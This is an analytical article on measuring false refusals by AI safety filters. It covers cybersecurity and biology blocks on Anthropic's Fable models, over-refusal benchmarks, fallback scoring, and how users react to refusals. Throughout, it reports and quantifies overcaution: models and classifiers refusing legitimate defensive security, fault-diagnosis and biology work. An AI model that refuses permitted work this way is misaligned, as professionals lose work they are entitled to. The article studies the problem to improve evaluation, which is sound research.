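| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 |

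The last two figures probably measure different things, so they can't be reliably multiplied to conclude that 16 of every 100 blocks remain (0.4 × 0.4). For September, ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% cut in false positives, while Axios reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session, a count that would include correct interventions. The November figure counts all cybersecurity blocks.

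### Looser policy or better classifier

The September figure also combines the effects of a policy change and a change in accuracy. Suppose Fable 5 blocked 100 requests, of which 50 were searches for flaws in source code, 40 were routine programming and 10 were harmful. Allowing the searches removes 50 blocks even if the classifier is no more accurate. If the new classifier also allows 10 of the routine requests, the total falls by 60%, and five-sixths of the drop comes from the policy change. With different starting numbers, most of the drop could come from better accuracy.

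Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 helps to separate the two because it reports tests of each on different traffic. One test used real requests to find flaws. A language model had sorted these requests, and Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the defensive ones than Fable 5 did, a drop that the new policy alone would produce.

The other test used purely defensive sessions that a language model picked out of general cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The sessions covered work such as secure coding and incident response, which Fable 5's policy already counted as benign. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these too, though more than Opus 5 did. Blocking such work was a mistake under both policies, so this result is better evidence that the filter became more accurate.

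The policy may also have helped reduce these blocks. Requests to find a flaw resemble requests to repair one, so a classifier that no longer has to block the first kind can block fewer of the second by mistake. A higher threshold could also have reduced these blocks, but the classifiers would then miss more harmful requests. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score on its test of harmful cybersecurity requests. This is some evidence against that explanation, but a perfect score on one set of examples doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy on harder ones.

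Pogorelec reports no new category of permitted work for Fable 5.2. If the safeguards are as robust as Anthropic says, the second reduction is therefore more likely to have come from a better classifier.

### Measuring false refusals on security work

Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from 2024, introduced a false refusal rate for cybersecurity. Testers send a model harmless requests that sound as if they might help an attacker, and measure the share it refuses. This rate is useful alongside the refusal rate for real attack requests, because a model can get a perfect score on one of them just by refusing everything or nothing. But the test prompts were synthetic, and working defenders may phrase their requests differently.

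*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, on 2,390 real requests from defenders. The requests came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All were legitimate under the competition's rules. Software searched the models' answers for typical refusal phrases.

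| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off possible routes of attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| All requests | 12.2% |

Claude refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. These rates include vague answers that left out the practical details, so outright refusals were rarer. The models were least helpful with hardening, which Anthropic treats as benign in its current policy.

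The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of other requests. But a list of forbidden words doesn't explain the pattern. Predictions of refusal based on such words and on claims of authorisation had an area under the ROC curve of 0.57, little better than guessing, while predictions based on a numerical representation of each request's whole meaning reached 0.83. The models seem to have learned to refuse whatever resembles an attack, which can look to a user like a keyword filter, as it did to Fable 5's critics.

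Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students claimed authorisation, for instance by saying they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. The two groups may have asked for different things, but when the researchers removed the claim and kept the task, refusals in the first group fell to 13.7%. The percentages imply that only about 140 requests contained such a claim, so refusals fell from roughly 30 to 19. The most striking result, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both a claim of authorisation and an attacker's vocabulary, is based on about ten requests.

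Campbell and colleagues consider this a failure to take authorisation into account. It could also be a reasonable inference that was wrong about these students, since attackers have good reason to claim permission. The competition had no malicious users, so it can't show whether such claims usually come from attackers.

The researchers also argue that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can use models without safeguards. This argument is persuasive for work those models do well, including most hardening and log analysis. It is weaker for skills that only the strongest models have, because refusing such requests can deny attackers help they couldn't get from an unrestricted model. Anthropic's distinction between flaws that other models can find and flaws they would miss follows the same reasoning.

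In newer systems, false refusals may come more from the filters around the model than from the model itself. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its filters on harmless requests about sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas, and the model refused none of them. A test of the model alone would therefore miss most of the false refusals a security professional encounters.

The measured false refusal rate also depends on the choice of questions. Fable 5's filter blocked none of the computer security exam questions in one outside test, yet Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all of its cybersecurity questions. Exam questions test knowledge of attacks, which Anthropic's policy allows, while practical tasks require the model to do the work. A low false refusal rate on exam questions is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on practical tasks.

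### Insecure code written by accident

A shop owner might ask for a page that looks up customers by name, and the model might write code that inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command. A visitor could then read every customer's record by typing a command instead of a name. Both the request and the code's intended use are harmless, so only an inspection of the code can catch the flaw.

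Insecure-code scanners use static analysis, which examines a program without running it. They check the code against rules that describe known types of mistake and grade each finding by severity. Code Shield, which Meta released in 2024 for use with its Llama models, first runs a quick search for suspicious patterns, then a slower analysis where needed. It then recommends whether the application should warn the user or block the code.

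Meta's researchers tested the underlying detector on hand-labelled code for the first CyberSecEval in 2023. They found that 96% of its flags were correct and that it caught 79% of the insecure code. If 300 of 1,000 pieces of code were insecure, a scanner with these rates would catch 237, miss 63 and wrongly flag about 10. Most flags are correct because insecure code is common, unlike misuse.

A scanner's user is also cooperative. The shop owner wants to know about the mistake, and nobody is rewording the request to get the flaw past the scanner. A warning is therefore often enough, and a false one takes a minute to read. Blocking makes more sense when an agent will run the code before anyone reads it, or when the flaw is severe. Pattern-based rules are weakest at detecting missing code. If a page doesn't check whether the visitor may see a record, every line in it can still look correct.

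Stronger models still write insecure code. In November 2026, Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reported results for Anthropic's coding tool on a set of programming tasks. FuncPass is the share of solutions that work, and SecPass is the share that are secure. If SecPass counts only code that also works, about 43% of the working solutions had a security flaw. Fable 5.2 was level with Fable 5.1 on security, but it was 72% cheaper and finished a typical task in 1.9 minutes instead of 7.2.

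Endor Labs sells security tools, so it has an interest in the finding. The company removed 63 solutions in which the model had reproduced a fix from its training, so the tasks seem to come from real projects whose flaws were later fixed. Flaws are probably more common on such tasks than in everyday programming. Still, one of the most heavily filtered models available often wrote insecure code, because its filters are designed to detect misuse.

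A strict misuse filter can make accidental flaws harder to remove. Fable 5's safety margin often blocks searches for security flaws, so a programmer may be unable to have the model check code it has written. Fable 5.1 allows these searches in source code, so the model can review its work before anyone runs it.

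## Measuring what the filter costs its users

Developers usually report false refusals as a share of requests or sessions. Neither figure measures how much work the filter spoils or which users are affected, and a test run without the filter can miss most of the disruption to users.

### Requests, sessions and users

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. If the flags were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be about 5% for a session of 50 harmless requests and about 39% for an agent that makes 500.

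False flags cluster because a classifier that misjudges one request is likely to misjudge others on the same subject. The filter may also check the same text many times, so one suspicious-looking file could trigger fallbacks throughout a project. WaveSpeedAI, which sells access to AI models, warns developers that a conversation with Fable 5 will keep producing refusals until they remove or rewrite the refused message.

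The table below compares two hypothetical filters that both flag 0.1% of requests. The first spreads its flags evenly over all users. The second flags 10% of the requests from 1% of users and none from anyone else.

| | Flags spread evenly | Flags concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Requests flagged | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50-request sessions with at least one flag | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Average flags in an affected session | 1 | 5 |
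| 500-call agent tasks with at least one flag | 39% | 1.0% |

The second filter's flags all go to the same 1% of users, who can hardly finish a session without several, even though the filter looks five times better when measured by session. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, is compatible with either pattern. A developer could show which pattern applies by publishing the share of users flagged in more than half of their sessions.

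Outside tests suggest that Fable's flags are concentrated in certain kinds of work. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, ran Fable 5.1 on its biology benchmarks 10,552 times. The system answered only 7 of the 100 tasks in one benchmark and refused every long task, but it never refused a task about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and it seldom refused to write routine analysis code. A geneticist who studies human disease could therefore have the opposite opinion of the filter from one who studies zebrafish. Refusals vary just as much in security work. Endor Labs ran 200 security-related coding tasks on Fable 5 in June and saw no refusals.

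### Over-refusal benchmarks

An over-refusal benchmark is a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 of them, including a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also has 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench, from 2024, is far larger because language models wrote its prompts, turning harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound alarming. Its hard subset consists of prompts that several leading models of the time refused.

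Researchers collect a model's answers and label each one as a refusal or not. Many early studies searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", a method that miscounts some answers as refusals and misses some real refusals. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks to six models and had two AI judges from other companies label the answers. For GPT-5 mini, a search for opening phrases labelled 32.8% of answers as refusals, compared with 20.9% for the judges, because the model often begins with a refusal and then answers anyway. For Claude Opus 5, which phrases its refusals conversationally, the search labelled 7.0% as refusals and the judges 11.5%.

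Jordan collected these results in August 2026. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused for four of the models:

| Benchmark | Opus 5: blocked by classifier | Opus 5: refused by model | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 17.4 | 6.2 | 32.8 | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| FalseReject (2025) | 13.0 | 15.7 | 45.2 | 26.3 | 27.1 |
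| EVOREFUSE (2025) | 10.1 | 2.2 | 11.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| HarmBench (harmful prompts) | 34.6 | 59.7 | 98.4 | 71.2 | 91.6 |

XSTest has become too easy to distinguish current models from one another, but FalseReject still distinguishes them. Researchers chose the prompts in the harder benchmarks to provoke refusals, so the high refusal rates on them don't predict how often a model will refuse an ordinary user.

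Anthropic's classifier produced 74% of Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. A researcher who counted only the refusals that the model wrote would report a refusal rate of 6% instead of 24%. The same omission can make a system look less safe than it is. On its own, Opus 5 refused 59.7% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, far fewer than Haiku 4.5, but the classifier's blocks bring the total to 94.3%.

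### Disputed labels and invented prompts

Researchers disagree about whether a partial answer counts as a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) labels an answer a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the core of what the user asked for. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses OR-Bench's three labels (direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal) and counts both kinds of refusal. Jordan's judges gave partial answers a separate label and did not count them as refusals. GPT-5's answer to the firework question, a circuit template without numbers, would probably be a refusal under the first rule but not under Jordan's. A developer could therefore lower a model's over-refusal rate on some benchmarks by training it to give vague answers instead of refusing.

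People can also disagree about which prompts are harmless. PHTest, a 2024 benchmark, labels more than a third of its prompts as controversial instead of harmless. In Jordan's data, Opus 5 and its classifier together refused 4.8% of the harmless prompts. Counting the controversial prompts as harmless too raises the rate to 8.6%.

A single answer per prompt is also a noisy measure. Jordan sent each refused prompt, except the harmful ones, to the same model four more times. Depending on the model, 2% to 15% of these prompts got a mix of answers and refusals. These shares are rough because the judges often disagreed about borderline answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share ranges from 1% to 29%, depending on the rule for handling these disagreements. Small changes in wording can also affect refusals. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), older open models asked to rate how offensive a text was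 tended to refuse more often when the instructions did not insist on an answer. Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time under those instructions.

Most benchmark prompts are invented and consist of one message, whereas professionals use models with files, data and a history of earlier work. LatchBio found that most refusals outside its biosecurity benchmarks came after the model had started its analysis. It had typically run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens before the filter stopped it. In 40% of these refusals, the model had opened a file in a format that biologists use for data on individual cells, so the data may have triggered some of the blocks. A benchmark of single questions would miss blocks triggered by data, as well as the loss of half-finished analyses.

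### How tests of the whole product count blocked tasks

Running a benchmark on the product with its filter on shows what users get. But the score depends on what happens to a blocked task, and testers made different choices:

| Tester | How it counted a blocked task |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Used the answer from the fallback model |
| Vals AI | Published one score with fallback answers and one that counted them as failures |
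| Agents' Last Exam | Published separate rates for tasks Fable 5 completed alone and tasks it handed over, and a combined rate |
| Anthropic, on two of its benchmarks | Gave it zero |

The choice of whether to count fallback answers matters most on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Vals AI accepted the fallback answers from Opus 4.8, and 55.56% when it counted them as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this moved the model from second place to 94th. The 37.6-point difference is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the filter must have blocked at least that share.

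A developer who has not turned on fallback would see the whole drop. With fallback, the score was 93.18%, so the filter can have lowered it by at most 6.8 points. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures, so a reader who looked only at the average would have missed the problem in science.

### Whether blocked tasks are harder to begin with

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the tasks it handed to Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 17.6%. The gap could be due to the weaker model, but the filter might also have picked out harder tasks. The test's tasks vary widely in difficulty. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the paper that describes the test, includes one set of results in which OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 passed 37.2% of tasks in the easiest tier and none in the hardest.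 A slightly different mix of tiers could therefore explain a gap of five points.

Working alone, Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the whole test, slightly less than its pass rate on the tasks it took over from Fable 5. This suggests that those tasks were not unusually hard, although Fable 5 had already done part of the work on some of them.

The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The evaluators reported that about 35% of tasks were refused, but the combined pass rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were handed over (0.85 × 22.8 + 0.15 × 17.6 = 22.0). Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, a leaderboard for the test, lists 147 public tasks. If the evaluators ran each of those once, the gap between 22.8% and 17.6% amounts to one to three tasks.

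Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows a larger gap and gives enough detail to work out the results for each group of tasks. Vals AI used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallback models.

| Test | Tasks handed over | Passed by Fable 5.1 alone | Passed after handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 211 of 244 (86%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 28 of 67 (42%) | 32 of 195 (16%) |

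SRE (site reliability engineering) is the work of keeping online services running. To learn why the handed-over tasks went so badly, a tester could run the fallback models alone on all 262 tasks. If they also passed about 42% of the 67 tasks that Fable 5.1 completed, the handed-over tasks must have been harder. If they passed only 16% of those 67, the gap would be due to the fallback models being weaker.

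### Comparisons that hold the tasks constant

Testers can control for task difficulty by giving the same model the same tasks under two filters. This comparison became possible in July, when Fable 5 returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Many users thought the model had become worse, but according to paddo, a rerun of the BridgeBench test showed that the model was unchanged and that the classifier was passing difficult tasks to Opus 4.8.

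Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports results from two other tests. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, Fable 5's score fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, still well above the 45.3% that Opus 4.8 scored alone. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks in diagnosing faults from the records of running systems, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On tasks that involved connecting software systems, it fell by only two points. On a set of 480 tasks from law, banking and consulting, Fable 5 solved 246 before the change and 243 after it.

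Mercor's and Vals AI's results both suggest that the filter affects people who diagnose faults in live systems. These users don't need to attack anything, but they may work with evidence that resembles a break-in. The fallback rate on SRE Bench was still 74% in September, after Anthropic loosened the filter, so the average reduction in false positives may have done little for these users.

The comparison of Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 also holds the tasks constant. Mythos 5.1 scored 5.1 points higher. Both paddo's post and a review by the software company Vellum report this gap, but they rely on the same measurement, from Anthropic's launch table. paddo calls the gap real because each score has a standard error of about two points. But the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, so a gap of at least 5.1 points would arise about 7% of the time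 even if there were no true difference. This calculation treats the two scores as independent, and pairing the results task by task could make the comparison more precise.

Anthropic's footnote describes the safeguards in that test as "earlier, less precise" ones, so users of the released version may lose less. A high fallback rate also doesn't always mean a large loss. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card for the original Fable 5, reports that 20.9% of Terminal-Bench runs switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, but that Fable 5 scored only slightly below Mythos 5 on most coding tests.

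How much a filter disrupts users' work also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. On one LatchBio benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a test in which AI agents control robots, found that attempts with a blocked reply succeeded only 5% of the time in Google's Antigravity tool. In Claude Code, they succeeded about as often as attempts with no blocked reply, so some harnesses apparently recover from a block much better than others. Testers should therefore measure the disruption in the harness that users have.

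Some drawbacks for users don't appear in any score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the test's secret questions for 30 days. A business with confidential data might decline to use the model for the same reason.

### How people react to refusals

Benchmarks measure whether an answer is correct, but a refusal can also annoy people or make them stop using a product. In 2024, Wester and colleagues compared several ways of denying a request. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that people in that study often found brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than denials that gave information or pointed to something else.

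Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger experiment with 480 people in the United States. Each participant put two questions to each of four simulated chatbots, which produced 3,840 ratings in all. Every question came with a harmless or a malicious role. For instance, a participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a book, or as someone looking for jokes to offend people with. GPT-4o had written five answers to each question in advance:

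- a full answer
- a partial answer, which gave general information without usable details
- a refusal that offered related information instead
- a refusal with an explanation
- a bare refusal

Each participant saw every kind of refusal once, including the partial answer, and full answers the rest of the time. They rated each response immediately on seven-point scales such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration.

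Participants rated all four alternatives lower than a full answer, and they rated the bare refusal lowest. The partial answer lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the system again by less than half as much as the bare refusal did. The other two refusals fell in between, with the explanation rated slightly higher, especially on transparency. Whether an answer matched the participant's expectations explained more of the variation in ratings than any other factor, while the assigned role had almost no effect.

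Participants in malicious roles also preferred full answers. A filter trained only to maximise user satisfaction would therefore help attackers, so satisfaction ratings are useful only alongside a measure of the harms the filter misses.

The result for partial answers may also be too favourable. The researchers made these answers vague and didn't disclose that anything was missing. Participants had no real task and rated the answers without having tried to use them. A chemist who discovered an hour later that the crucial step was missing might be angrier than one who got an honest refusal at once. The experiment didn't test answers that openly withhold details, such as GPT-5's firework answer, which said it wouldn't give numbers.

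Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models rarely gave partial answers. Reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked partial answers below the other kinds of refusal. OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced later that year, made partial answers more common in its own models.

These experiments measured opinions after single exchanges, so they can't show how many people rephrase the question, move to another product or give up. A developer can find that out only from real use.

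### Measuring both errors together

A combined evaluation tests one version of the whole system, at the thresholds that users face, for false refusals, missed harms and their consequences.

An operator can estimate how many harmless exchanges its filter flags by having experts label a random sample of the flags. The hypothetical service with 10 million exchanges a day produces about 10,950 flags a day at a threshold of 0.6, of which 950 are correct. In a sample of 1,000 flags, the experts would find about 87 harmful exchanges, and the operator could estimate the number of false flags, about 10,000 a day, to within about 200. The experts should not know which exchanges the filter flagged, so the sample also needs some that it passed. They should be able to mark a case as disputed, and the operator should report the results with and without those cases. To measure the rate for a small profession,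 the operator has to sample that profession's members separately, since a random sample may contain hardly any.

Labelled traffic is much less useful for measuring missed harms. This filter misses only 50 harmful exchanges a day among nearly 10 million others, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. Looking just below the threshold helps, because 40 of the 50 score between 0.3 and 0.6. But about 190,000 harmless exchanges also score in that range, so the experts would have to read almost 5,000 to find one missed harm.

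**Adversarial tests** supply the harmful requests that live samples lack. They must use the same thresholds as the traffic sample, or a developer could measure false refusals with a loose filter and resistance to attack with a strict one. Jordan's results show why both rates should be reported together. Haiku 4.5 refused 98% of HarmBench prompts but also 33% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 71% and 10%. Sol didn't necessarily help with the other 29% of harmful prompts, because a safe partial answer doesn't count as a refusal. Testers should therefore also grade how much harm the answers could do, as Yuan and colleagues did.

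An operator can measure how false flags affect task completion by running a randomised trial on flagged requests that a second check has found harmless and that could do little damage. The system answers a random half of them normally and sends the rest to the fallback model. This avoids comparing flagged tasks with unflagged ones, which may differ in difficulty. If users finish 80% of the tasks in the first group and 65% in the second, they finish 15 fewer tasks for every 100 false flags. For high-risk subjects, where such a trial would be reckless, trusted-access users could run the same tasks with and without the filter.

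**Retries and abandonment.** One blocked task can produce many refusals if the user keeps rephrasing or the harness retries automatically, so the operator should count tasks as well as refusals. Attackers also retry, which is a reason to count only conversations that the experts have labelled harmless. Abandonment can make a bad filter look better. If all the false flags fall on 1% of users and half of those users leave, the false flag rate drops from 0.1% to about 0.05%, although the filter hasn't changed. The operator should track whether users return after a false flag and compare them with similar users who weren't flagged.

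Letting users appeal blocks gives the operator a steady supply of probable mistakes. Appeals don't reveal the harms a filter missed, because an attacker who got an answer has no reason to complain. Users who appeal may also differ from those who don't, so if reviewers uphold 150 of 200 appeals, that doesn't mean 75% of all blocks were wrong. Reviewers should also check a random sample of undisputed blocks. Users may also overlook a block. When Fable 5 launched, Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log instead of in the answer, and professional testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.
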